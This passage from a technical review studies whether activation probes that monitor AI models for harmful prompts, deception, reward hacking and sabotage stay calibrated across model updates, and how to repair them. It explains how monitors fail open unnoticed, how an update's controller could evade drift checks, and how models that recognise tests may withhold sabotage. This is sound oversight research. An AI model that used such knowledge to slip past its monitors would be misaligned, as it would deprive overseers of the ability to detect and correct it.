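| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | 74% → 37% | 0.055 (fails open) |

In the worst case (first row), the false alarm rate on benign prompts rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The same update lowered AUROC by only 0.0058, the largest AUROC change in the study. Ten comparisons failed closed, and in all ten the probe also detected more of the harmful prompts, as expected if scores had risen for both classes.

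The monitor failed open in only one comparison, between two versions of Mistral's chat model. Detection fell from 0.738 to 0.365, while AUROC fell by 0.004. The prompt format did not change, but the new version also handles word positions and long contexts differently, and the experiment does not separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the new weights. One case is too few to say how often updates make monitors fail open.

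Eight of the nine comparisons in the study's first half failed closed. In the second half, two failed closed and one failed open. These counts do not show that some kinds of update are riskier than others, because the two halves differ in several ways. The first half starts from base models, mostly compares them with their chat versions, and feeds every model raw text. The second half mostly compares chat models with later releases or training stages and uses each model's chat format. Shire and Kim also chose the updates in the second half, but not the first, by a rule fixed in advance.

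The position the probe reads can reverse the direction of the failure. In the main results for the second half, the probes use activations averaged over the user's message. When Shire and Kim instead trained the probes on the last position of the chat prompt, three of the nine comparisons failed open and none failed closed. For the update from Llama-3-8B's chat model to Llama-3.1-8B's, the false-alarm rate more than doubled with the averaged probe and halved with the last-position probe. The layer also changed in some of these comparisons, so position may not be the only cause.

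The unpublished study of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B checkpoints that Shire and Kim summarise used a 5% target and found less drift after updates to post-trained models than after updates to base models. The four later post-training steps that Shire and Kim tested fit this pattern, with false-alarm ratios between 0.78 and 1.06. But the update that failed open also started from a chat model, so a developer can't rely on the pattern.

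Loosening the target from 1% to 5% reduced the number of comparisons that failed closed from ten of 18 to five, but the five that dropped out still had ratios of 1.6 to 1.8, down from 2.1 to 3.2. Some of the apparent damage at 1% could also be sampling error. With 1,000 benign prompts, a 1% threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores, and even without an update the true rate varies around the target with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Smaller samples increase this error. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), thresholds set for a 5% rate on 100 benign prompts produced rates of 4% to 9% on other benign prompts.

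Shire and Kim therefore ran a second test on seven updates to check whether the new model misses the target by clearly more than the old model does. At the 1% target, only the new Mistral and Gemma models did. At 5%, where the threshold depends on more prompts, six of the seven new models did. The updates did move the operating point, but the exact ratio for each milder case at 1% is uncertain.

### Which training moves the threshold

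Shire and Kim compared kinds of training on the same model by fine-tuning Mistral-7B v0.1 with small adapters. They trained one adapter on general instructions (the Alpaca dataset) and another on safety data (PKU-SafeRLHF). They trained a third on a different safety dataset, but some of its conversations contained test prompts, so the comparison between the first two is cleaner. After 25 training steps, the safety adapter had raised the false-alarm rate at the worst layer to 21 times its target, while the general adapter had raised it to 1.6 times.

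The difference comes from how far each adapter moved the benign activations along the probe's weight vector. At the layer the probe reads, the general adapter moved the average benign activation by 28.9 units and the safety adapter moved it by 51.2, where a unit is one standard deviation of a coordinate. Both movements were almost perpendicular to the weight vector, with cosines of −0.001 and 0.041. But the effect on the score depends on the distance multiplied by the cosine, which is about −0.04 for the general adapter and 2.1 for the safety adapter. A safety update can therefore move activations almost perpendicular to the probe's weight vector and still push many benign prompts over the threshold.

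Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. They have not shown that this is the cause, and each adapter comes from a single training run. The average error in the false-alarm rate was largest after 25 training steps and smaller after 100 and 400, so longer training did not make it worse.

General measures of similarity between the two models don't reliably predict whether the threshold will hold either. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard measure of how alike the activations are was at least 0.993 at every layer, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling. Yet the false-alarm rate tripled. The problem also occurs with nonlinear probes. A small neural network trained on the same activations failed closed in seven of the nine first-half comparisons, compared with eight for the linear probe.

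### The mean and spread of the benign scores

The false-alarm rate depends only on the benign scores, and two numbers describe most of what an update does to them. Shire and Kim call their description the two-moment model, after the mean and the standard deviation. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities afterwards. The model replaces each old score s(x) with

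s̃(x) = μ₁ + (s(x) − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the new values reach T. In other words, it assumes that the update shifts and stretches the whole distribution but otherwise keeps its shape. If the benign mean rises from 0 to 0.4 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, a prompt that used to score 1.8 now scores 0.4 + 1.8 × 1.2 = 2.56. It was safely below the threshold of 2.33 and now triggers an alarm. For normally distributed scores, the false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to 5.4%.

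Shire and Kim registered their predictions for the second half of the study before any of its evaluation scores existed. Across the nine updates and seven layers per update, the model reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases (90.5%). A simpler version that included only the shift did so in 73% of cases.

These figures make both versions look better than they are, because the rate hardly changed in most of the 63 cases. In the 22 cases where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was close enough in 77% and the shift alone in 41%. The gap was wider in the first half of the study, where the rate moved in 120 cases and the figures were 86% and 27%. Updates therefore change the spread of the scores as well as their mean, so subtracting a constant would often be a poor correction.

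The model explains a change after the fact, because it needs μ₁ and σ₁, which a developer can measure only once the successor exists. Shire and Kim computed both from the same prompts whose false-alarm rate they were explaining. To predict the false-alarm rate on new traffic, a developer would have to estimate μ₁ and σ₁ from other prompts.

### A check that needs no harmful examples

The estimated-rate check does this with a reference set, the stored benign prompts that originally set the threshold. The developer runs them through the successor, takes the mean and standard deviation of the new scores, and computes

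G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

where Φ is the normal distribution function from the AUROC formula. The numerator estimates the new false-alarm rate and the denominator the old one, both on the assumption that the scores are normal. In the example above, G = 5.4%/1% = 5.4. The check raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. It needs no new labels, and no harmful prompts at all.

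Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of an update, a dataset and a layer from the first half of the study. On average, about 103 of these were damaged, meaning that the real false-alarm rate on other benign prompts had at least doubled or halved. They compared the check with several alternatives:

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or ended below 0.70 | 2% | 100% |
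| Estimated rate (G) | 92% | 90% |
| Direct count of benign prompts above T | 94% | 89% |
| Test for any change in the score distribution | 97% | 54% |

The AUROC rule flagged only two cases, while the general test for a changed distribution flags too many, because it also reacts to changes that hardly affect the false-alarm rate. Counting the alarms on the reference set is simpler than estimating the rate and works about as well. The estimate may be more useful with a small reference set, since it uses every score and not just the few near the threshold. With 200 prompts, it separated damaged from undamaged cases better than the count did.

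The check has weaknesses that the averages don't show. For the Qwen2.5 update, about three layers were damaged and the check found only one of them. For the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, it raised a false warning on two of the three undamaged layers. Only one of the 18 main comparisons failed open, so the results are little evidence of how well the check detects that kind of failure. Shire and Kim also ran simulations in which they shifted all the scores by a fixed amount. The check detected 95% of the damaging shifts but cleared only 57% of the harmless ones, which suggests that it would err on the side of caution. At least 80% of its false warnings came from downward shifts. A hostile party who controls the update can also evade the check.

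The average false-alarm rate over all benign prompts can hide a large increase on one kind of prompt. The update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini raised the overall rate by only 17%, which counts as undamaged, but it more than doubled the rate on harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words. In the Mistral update from base to chat, the share of those prompts flagged at one middle layer rose from 5% to 48%. According to Shire and Kim, the probes that Tsatsos transferred to distilled models also flagged more prompts of this kind, although he had judged the probes reusable by their AUROC. Legitimate security work by research agents would probably trigger many such false alarms.

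### What each failure costs

Suppose a developer's agents complete 20,000 harmless tasks a day and a probe scores each task once. At a false-positive rate of 1.01%, staff would receive 202 false alarms a day. If a successor model raised the rate to 15.12%, as in the Mistral case, they would receive 3,024. At an assumed ten minutes per alarm, daily review time would rise from 34 hours to 504, requiring 63 people on eight-hour shifts instead of about four. These rates come from a probe for harmful prompts on a 7-billion-parameter model, so the example illustrates scale and is not a forecast for sabotage probes.

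Failing closed can also reduce the share of harmful cases that staff see. In the Mistral case, the probe flagged 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 79% after it. If staff can read only 200 alarms a day and pick them at random, they now see about 7% of the alarms, and so only about 5% of the harmful cases. They could avoid most of this loss by reading the highest scores first, because the ranking is still good. This amounts to raising the threshold, which is also the simplest repair. Reading the highest scores first doesn't help if every alarm automatically stops the agent, in which case 15% of harmless tasks would stop.

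The problem is worse for agents because a monitor usually scores them more than once per task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that if each of n harmless steps has an independent false-alarm probability p, the probability of at least one alarm during the task is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten steps per task, the example would have about 1,900 interrupted tasks a day before the update and 16,100 after it. Steps within a task usually resemble each other, so the true figures would probably be lower, but a per-prompt rate is still a poor guide to the number of interrupted tasks.

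A threshold for whole tasks is also harder to set. According to a bound that Gao uses, a developer needs at least 299 independent harmless tasks to show with 95% confidence that a threshold interrupts no more than 1% of harmless tasks. Extra steps from the same task do not count towards the 299.

Thresholds can fail without any update to the model. Gao monitored an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B for signs that it was about to follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Each case was ten attempts at the same task, and he set the thresholds on separate tasks. Thresholds meant to give false alarms in at most 10% of cases gave them in 18.7% to 20.0%. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, but at its 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. A developer who replaces the model and gives the successor new kinds of work at the same time would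 have both problems.

Failing open is harder to notice because it creates no extra work for staff. If the successor behaves like the second Mistral chat model, false alarms drop from 202 a day to about 11, while the probe misses 63 or 64 of every 100 harmful cases instead of 26. The developer might conclude from the drop in alarms that the new model is better behaved. In a self-improvement loop, the model could then influence the next generation's data or code for some time before anyone looked closely. Running the reference set through both models helps to distinguish better behavior from a shift in the probe's scores. The set contains the same benign prompts each time, so if fewer of them reach T on the successor, the scores have moved, and the drop in alarms may have nothing to do with the model's conduct.

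## How is a probe repaired or rebuilt for a successor?

A developer whose probe has failed on a successor can change the probe's threshold, change how it rescales activations, change which coordinates it reads, or retrain it. Changing the threshold takes minutes and a stored file of harmless prompts. Retraining requires labelled examples of the behaviour the probe should detect, which are hard to get for deception or sabotage. The table lists the repairs from the least work to the most.

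| Repair | What the developer needs | What changes | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | Stored benign prompts | T | A worse ranking |
| Re-estimate means and spreads | Prompts with the same mix of classes as the training data | The rescaling of each coordinate | Rotated directions |
| Realign | The same unlabelled prompts run through both models | A map from new coordinates to old ones | Lost information, and often the false-alarm rate |
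| Add a few labels | A few hundred labelled examples from the successor | The score's scale, or a small new probe | Lost information, and cases the sample lacks |
| Refit | A full labelled training set | Everything | Lost information, and labels that do not fit the successor |

### A new threshold

To reset the threshold T, the developer runs the stored benign prompts through the successor, scores them with the old probe, and sets T to the lowest score that at most 1% of the prompts reach. With 1,000 prompts, T is the tenth-highest score. The probe's weight vector, offset and layer stay the same.

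Shire and Kim tested this on the nine comparisons in the first half of their study, where the old threshold had produced up to 17 times as many false alarms as before. With the new threshold, the average false-alarm rate on other benign prompts was 0.98 to 1.02 times the target. With fresh benign prompts in place of the stored ones, it was 0.96 to 1.02 times the target.

Re-setting the threshold does not restore the old detection rate. In the worst Mistral case, the probe detected 40% of harmful prompts before the update, 79% after it, and only 35% after the threshold was re-set. A new threshold also can't help if harmful and harmless prompts no longer separate along w. In the toy model rotated by 90°, both score around 0, so a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless prompts catches about 1% of the harmful ones.

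The benign prompts used to reset the threshold have to resemble the successor's traffic. The unpublished study of OLMo-3 and Apertus checkpoints found that resetting the threshold restored the false-alarm rate only when the benign inputs came from the same population as those used to set the old one. If a successor takes on new kinds of research work, the developer therefore needs benign examples of that work. The developer must also keep the benign prompts away from untrusted models, because a few planted prompts can raise the threshold so far that the probe misses what it is meant to detect.

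A developer without stored prompts might use live traffic and choose the new T so that the same share of traffic scores at or above it as before. This worked in Shire and Kim's tests when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the extra harmful prompts filled the top of the ranking, which raised T and reduced detection to between 21% and 23% on the main dataset.

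### New means and standard deviations

Many probes first rescale each coordinate of the activation, using zᵢ = (hᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ, where the mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ come from the old model. If an update shifts or stretches a coordinate, mᵢ and sᵢ become outdated. The developer can recompute them on the successor and keep w, b and T. In the toy model, this completely undoes the shift of (−3, 0). Recomputing them can't undo a rotation, because it adjusts each coordinate separately.

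The repair works only if the prompts have the same mix of classes as the probe's training set. Researchers usually train probes on equal numbers of harmful and benign examples, so each mᵢ lies halfway between the two classes. Suppose that on some coordinate benign prompts average −1 and harmful ones +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The balanced set then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41. If this coordinate alone is the score, a 1% false-alarm rate puts T at 0.94 on the rescaled axis. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation from benign prompts only changes them to −1 and 1. The rescaled benign scores then centre on 0 while T stays at 0.94, which raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 17% even though the model has not changed.

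Shire and Kim saw the same effect. Repairing the probe with its balanced training prompts left the false-alarm rate at 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. With traffic that was 1% harmful, the rate was 5 to 10 times the target on one dataset and over 20 times on the other. In eight of nine comparisons using that traffic, the repair was worse than doing nothing. The repair has a narrow use, because a developer who still has a balanced labelled set could usually refit the whole probe.

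### Mapping the new activations back to the old ones

Realignment tries to reverse the movement of the activations. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models, so that prompt i yields an activation hᵢ in the old model and h′ᵢ in the successor. After subtracting each model's average activation, the developer looks for the matrix A that best turns the new vectors into the old ones:

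minimise Σᵢ ‖Ah′ᵢ − hᵢ‖²

The old probe then reads the mapped activation. Leaving out the averages, the repaired score is

s(Ah′) = w·(Ah′) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + b

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the successor, with weight vector Aᵀw. It takes no more compute to run than the old probe, and it can't outperform the best linear probe that a developer with plenty of labels could fit. In effect, realignment is a way to find a good weight vector without labels. If the successor stores Rh wherever the old model stored h, a perfect fit gives A = Rᵀ, so Aᵀw = Rw, which recovers the old scores.

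For a model of width 4,096, A has about 16.8 million entries, far more than 1,000 prompts can determine, so the fit needs a restriction. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖A‖² on large entries. If the columns of H and H′ are the centred old and new activations, the solution is

A = HH′ᵀ(H′H′ᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The orthogonal Procrustes method instead allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and distances. Its solution is A = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of HH′ᵀ.

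Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update and layer. No repair was needed in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the other 111. The personal-data probes had lost 0.13–0.15 AUROC, and realignment restored them to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The harmful-prompt probes recovered to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update. These are the best label-free results in each group, so they may slightly overstate how well the method works. Random rotations, and maps fitted after shuffling the pairs, made the probes worse, so the recovery came from matching each prompt with itself.

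Shire and Kim fitted ridge and Procrustes maps on 1,000 stored benign prompts and kept the old probe and threshold. The ranking stayed intact throughout, but the ridge map left the false-alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases (nine first-half comparisons, nine second-half updates and nine adapter runs). The Procrustes map missed by that much in 13 cases. In six of the second-half updates, the old threshold had kept the false-alarm rate within a factor of 1.5 of the old rate without a map, so the ridge map caused the error.

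According to Shire and Kim's summary of the unpublished study of OLMo-3 and Qwen3, realignment closed much of the gap between frozen and refitted probes. In some cases, though, the realigned probe's performance levelled off below the refitted probe's or was worse than the frozen probe's.

### Why both results can be true

The two studies used different measures of success. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, and neither condition depends on the threshold. Shire and Kim had no stale probes by Duan's criteria, so realignment in their tests had no damaged ranking to repair and could only change the false-alarm rate.

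A map can restore the ranking and still miss the target false-alarm rate if it slightly compresses the scores. The ridge map probably does this, because it sends to zero any part of a new activation that lies outside the directions in which the reference prompts vary, and 1,000 prompts cover fewer than a quarter of the 4,096 dimensions. Mapped activations therefore tend to lie too close to the average. In the earlier example with T = 2.33, shrinking every score by 10% leaves AUROC at 0.96 but lowers false alarms from 1% to 0.5% and detection from 57% to 47%. Shrinking the scores by 6% is enough to miss the target by a factor of 1.5.

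Compression may be only part of the explanation. Shire and Kim also expected compression, but a prediction they had registered about the spread of the mapped scores failed. Procrustes maps, which can't shrink activations, did not consistently beat ridge maps either. In a separate test on seven updates, which type of map did better depended on how heavily they had penalised large weights when training the probe.

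Duan also reports that none of the 111 stale probes needed score calibration, which adjusts the scale of the scores. The usual calibration methods apply an increasing function to the scores, which leaves their order unchanged and so can't improve AUROC. Calibration alone therefore couldn't have counted as a successful repair by Duan's criterion, and the finding doesn't show that the scale was right.

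Both sets of results support the same procedure. The developer first measures the ranking and the false-alarm rate on the successor. If only the false-alarm rate has changed, a new threshold is enough, and realignment adds risk for no benefit. If the ranking has deteriorated, the developer realigns or refits the probe and then sets a new threshold on the repaired probe's scores.

The developer should set the new threshold on different prompts from those used to fit the map. A ridge map with more entries than data reproduces the old activations better on the prompts it was fitted to than on others. Scores on those prompts would therefore look almost unchanged, and the developer would choose a threshold close to the old one even if scores on new prompts had shrunk.

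### A few hundred new labels

If repairs without labelled data fail, some labelled examples from the successor may be enough to fit a small correction. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, measured how many labels such a repair takes. They placed probes inside Llama-Guard-3, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, to estimate when its verdicts were wrong. They simulated 100 episodes in which a new category of harmful content entered the traffic. In each episode, they labelled 300 items, updated the probes, and tested them on another 300. If an update failed the test, they labelled 300 more, up to four rounds in total.

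This repaired 79 of the 100 episodes, 64 of them in the first round. An episode took a median of 600 labels, including the test items. Using every available label, up to 3,720 in an episode, raised the number of repairs only to 87. The updated probe detected more than the old one in only 44 of the 79 repaired episodes.

Only the traffic changed in these episodes, not the model, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much work it takes to move a probe to a successor. The closest case to a model update is one of the failed episodes, in which Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama-Guard-3 and refitted the probes with 300 fresh labels. The combination met the original standard in all five training runs on a large test set, and in four of five on a new set of 300 items. Another language model, GPT-5-Nano, supplied the labels. That works for harmful content because the evidence is in the text,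 but GPT-5-Nano could not reliably label well-hidden sabotage.

### A full refit

A full refit repeats the probe's original training on the successor. The developer runs the labelled examples through the new model, chooses the layer and pooling rule again, fits w and b, and sets a new threshold.

Retraining a harmful-request probe on the successor takes very little work, because the labels depend only on the prompts and can be reused. Shire and Kim's training set has 4,000 prompts, and running them once through the successor takes about as much computation as running 2,000 prompts through both models for a realignment. A developer who has kept the training set therefore has little reason to prefer realignment for this kind of probe.

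Refitting the probe recovered nearly all the lost AUROC in Duan's tests, but only about half the lost accuracy in the coding run from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. In Shire and Kim's tests, where there was little to recover, refitting changed AUROC by a median of 0.002.

A perfect score is weak evidence that a refitted probe measures the same thing as the old one. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes refitted to three versions of Gemma-9B all reached a perfect score by layer 24, even the one fitted to the untrained base version.

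### Labels for deception, reward hacking and sabotage

A label such as "this agent is sabotaging the experiment" describes what a particular model did, and a newly trained successor has not yet done anything to label. The developer can run the old model's labelled transcripts through the successor, but the successor then reads another model's text instead of choosing its own actions. A probe trained on those activations may learn to recognise text that contains sabotage, whether or not the successor would ever write it. Probes that read responses may also degrade faster than probes that read prompts. In a small test by Duan, covering 12 combinations, response probes lost 0.082 AUROC after updates, while prompt probes lost 0.030.

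Real examples are also rare, so researchers train probes on substitutes. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by the company's research agents. At that rate, a developer would have to go through about 14 million decisions to find 300 blocked ones, and many of those would be mistakes rather than sabotage.

**Instructed deception.** The researcher tells the model to answer some questions honestly and others deceptively. Every successor can produce its own examples this way, and the instruction supplies the label. Shire and Kim report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes that separated deceptive answers from control answers with an AUROC above 0.998 on one model. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe still missed 4% of the deceptive answers in one dataset. But a model that lies on request is also following an instruction, so a probe can score well by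 detecting the instruction or the role-play. Neither would be present if a model deceived its developer for its own reasons.

Synthetic deceptive transcripts, written by another model or a person, may look artificial to the model that reads them. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish tests from real use. They applied it to four datasets designed to study deception, where it classed 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts as tests. The exact shares are uncertain because the probe had an AUROC of 0.82 on the data used to select it. In some of the scripted conversations, those with deceptive actions also looked more like tests than the honest ones. A deception probe trained on such data could learn to detect tests, and it would then miss deception in real work.

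Probes that detect harmful requests can fail badly when their inputs no longer resemble their training data. *False Sense of Security* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that such probes were over 98% accurate on test data from the same source as the training data, but that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from other sources. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns. In the same study, a classifier based on word counts did about as well as the probes, so much of what they learned may have been vocabulary. A probe of this kind could miss a successor's sabotage simply because it is written in a different style from the synthetic examples used to train the probe.

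Some probes outperform text-only classifiers by a wider margin. Sandoval and Topcu compared activation probes with a classifier trained only on words and phrases, using both to find unsafe content that a safety model had missed. The probes found more of it in all twelve tests. They were detecting the model's own errors, which are closer to a sabotage probe's target than harmful requests are.

Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task's scoring instead of solving the task, is easier to label. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes two methods. Researchers can make the honest solution impossible, so that any passing answer must be a hack, or plant a tempting shortcut and record whether the model takes it. The successor produces the examples, and a program can label many of them. According to *Breaking Bad*, Bergen and colleagues (2026) used planted shortcuts, and their probes caught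 some hacks that had been missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning.

Probes for reward hacking still have to generalise to loopholes nobody has found yet. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) therefore trains its main probes on data from outside the environment they will monitor, and uses a probe trained on the actual loophole only for comparison. *Breaking Bad* uses no examples of hacking. It looks for an internal state that comes before the hack, when the task is going badly, and steers the model to test whether that state causes hacking. A probe for this state can raise false alarms when a model struggles without cheating, and could miss sabotage of a task that is going well.

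The same approach is harder to apply to sabotage. A developer can plant an opportunity to sabotage an experiment, but a model that recognises the test can refrain from sabotage. The collected examples would then come mainly from models that are careless or fail to recognise the test.

**Model organisms.** A researcher can also train a copy of the successor to sabotage and use its transcripts as positive examples. The copy's sabotage comes from training rather than from an instruction in the prompt. But this training also changes the model, so a probe fitted to the copy may fail on the unmodified successor, just as the old probe may fail after retraining. The results on Anthropic's sleeper agents are mildly encouraging, but those models had artificial triggers, and sabotage that arises during ordinary training may be represented differently inside the model.

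Each kind of substitute example has its own artefact that a probe might learn, such as the instruction, the staged setting or the extra training. Testing a probe on a different kind of example from the one it was trained on therefore tells a developer more than testing it on held-out examples of the same kind. If a probe trained on instructed lies also detects a model organism's sabotage, it is at least not relying on the wording of an instruction. It may still miss a model that conceals its aims without having been told or trained to.

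### When the activations no longer correspond

Duan's method assumes that the successor has the same architecture and tokeniser as the old model. Shire and Kim left out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the width changed, and kept a Mistral update with a new tokeniser out of their main results. The repair results above therefore do not cover a newly designed successor.

A change of width is the easiest to handle mathematically. If the successor has width 5,120 and the old model has width 3,584, the matrix A that maps new activations to old ones has 3,584 rows and 5,120 columns. The ridge formula works without modification, and the new probe Aᵀw has 5,120 entries, which matches the successor's activations. The standard Procrustes method requires equal widths because a rotation can't change the number of dimensions.

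A new tokeniser splits the same text at different points, so the twelfth token in one model may not match the twelfth in the other. The developer can still pair the two models' activation averages over whole prompts, but a map fitted on averages may not work for a probe that reads single tokens. A new chat template also changes the prompt's last token.

If the number of layers changes, the developer also has to find out which new layer corresponds to the old one, and there may not be a single match. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) fits maps between several layers at once and tests them with probes on 42 pairs of models. One version of the test uses labelled validation data to choose a different probe for the mapped activations, so that version is not label-free.

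Even a map that fits well can fail to carry a particular probe across. *Social-JEPA* (2026), a study of separately trained world models and not of language models, lists three causes:

- The map does not generalise beyond the inputs used to fit it.
- It stretches some directions far more than others, so small errors become large ones.
- The task depends on features that a linear map does not preserve.

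For a sabotage probe, the last of these is the most worrying. The developer fits the map on ordinary prompts, which would rarely trigger whatever the old model computed only during sabotage. The fit could be excellent on average and still lose the direction the probe uses.

A successor's version number is a poor guide to which repair a probe needs. Between versions 0.2 and 0.3 of the Mistral-7B base model, all 289 weight arrays in the body of the network are identical, and only the vocabulary tables grew. Shire and Kim found that the two versions produced the same activations on their prompts, so an old probe would need no repair. But after a new pretraining run, the developer has to refit the probe, fit a map between the two models, or read both models through a shared interface.

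## Do other ways of reading a model's internals carry over better?

Researchers also read activations with sparse autoencoders, crosscoders, language models that describe activations in words, and interfaces that several models share. These tools are all trained on the activations of particular models, so an update can leave them out of date, as it can a probe. They differ in how much a developer has to rebuild for a successor and whether the rebuilt tool still detects what the old one did. Nearly all the evidence comes from small open models, and none of it involves sabotage by a research agent.

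### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a dictionary that breaks an activation into a few recognisable parts. It stores thousands of directions d₁, d₂, …, called features, and approximates each activation as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + c

where c is a constant vector and almost all of the strengths fᵢ are zero. Training needs no labels, because the aim is only to rebuild h accurately from few features. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "Python code". A monitor can watch one named feature, or a probe can take all the strengths as its input. After an update, both the dictionary and the names may be wrong.

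Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested whether dictionaries carry over from a base model to its chat version. They replaced the chat model's activations at a middle layer with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. On Mistral-7B, according to Tsatsos, the base model's dictionary recovered 98.85% of the chat model's prediction loss, and a dictionary trained on the chat model itself recovered 99.01%. The scale makes both dictionaries look better because its zero point is a model whose activations at that layer are all set to zero, which raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37. A score of 98.85% therefore means an extra loss of about 0.10, compared with about 0.09 for the chat model's own dictionary.

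These scores exclude the fewer than 1% of activations with unusually large norms, which occur mostly at the first token and at line breaks. The base dictionary reconstructed these activations very badly. Kissane and colleagues fixed this by training the dictionary on another 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for a new one, but did not check whether the adapted features were as easy to interpret as the originals. On Gemma v1 2B, the base dictionary did not transfer at all, which they attribute to an unusually large difference in weights between the base and chat models.

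A later paper, *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), found that a dictionary's features often fire in different places on an updated model, even when the update has little effect on reconstruction. It tested dictionaries of 65,536 features trained on six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. The dictionaries reconstructed activations 7% to 8% less well on chat models reading chat data. Most of that loss, about 5%, came from the switch to chat data, and only 2% to 3% came from the new weights. But on tokens where the two models' activations had clearly diverged, the features active in both models made up only 10% to 50% of those active in either.

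Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, and studied it in refusals by Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. For each model, they listed the 64 features that responded most to harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined each list into a direction and removed it from the chat model's activations. Removing the chat model's direction cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while removing the base model's direction cut it only to about 70%. A developer who had used the base model to choose features to monitor would have been watching mostly the wrong ones, even though the dictionary still reconstructed activations well. Some of the mismatch may come from the prompt format, since they read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a line break.

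*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a self-improvement loop. The experiment started from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and trained each model only on text written by its predecessor, for five generations. A parallel line of models received the same amount of training on real text, which separates the effect of synthetic text from that of further training. Compared with this control, the original dictionary fitted each generation of Pythia worse than the last. In Gemma, the fit stayed nearly stable at an early layer but got steadily worse at a late one.

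Training the dictionary further on each generation removed most of the reconstruction gap. In Pythia, however, classifiers that used only the best one, two or five features still did worse than in the control, while classifiers that used every feature did about as well as in the control. The information was there, but it was spread over more features.

Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen using a simplified, linear autoencoder. If W holds the feature directions and z their strengths, the reconstruction is Wz. Any rotation Q gives new directions WQ and new strengths Qᵀz. The reconstruction stays the same because WQQᵀz = Wz. Suppose one feature is 1 for harmful requests and another is 1 for French text, and each is otherwise 0. After a 45° rotation, the first new feature has strength 0.71 for both a harmful English request and a harmless French one. Neither new feature alone can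 identify harmful requests, but subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by 0.71 recovers the original harmful-request feature.

The effect did not appear consistently in Gemma, and each line of models comes from a single training run. The loop was also extreme. After five generations without any real text, Pythia's perplexity on real text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, was 2.13 times that of the control. A developer whose models improve from one generation to the next may see less drift. Still, I would trust a monitor built on a few named features less than a probe over the whole dictionary. Switching to such a probe gives up much of the dictionary's appeal, which is that a person can see why the alarm went off.

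### Looking for what an update added

A crosscoder is a dictionary for comparing two models. The researcher runs the same text through both, joins the two activations into one long vector, and trains a single dictionary on the result. Each feature then has one strength but two directions. Leaving out the constants,

h_old ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,old  and  h_new ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,new

If a feature's direction has near-zero length in the old model but not in the new one, the update probably introduced that concept. If neither length is near zero, the models share the concept.

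Crosscoders suit a succession of models because the developer doesn't have to carry a tool over or know in advance what to look for. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a way to track how concepts shift or emerge during fine-tuning. But the developer has to train a new crosscoder for every pair of models, and someone has to interpret the features it lists. If a feature looks suspicious, its direction in the successor can then serve as the weight vector of a probe on that model.

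Galichin and colleagues cite a crosscoder that found recognisable changes in instruction-tuned models, including features for tool use and apologies. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different architectures, which could include a model and a successor from a new pretraining run. Its crosscoder reserves some features for each model alone. The features exclusive to a Qwen model included one that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and a Llama model had one for American exceptionalism.

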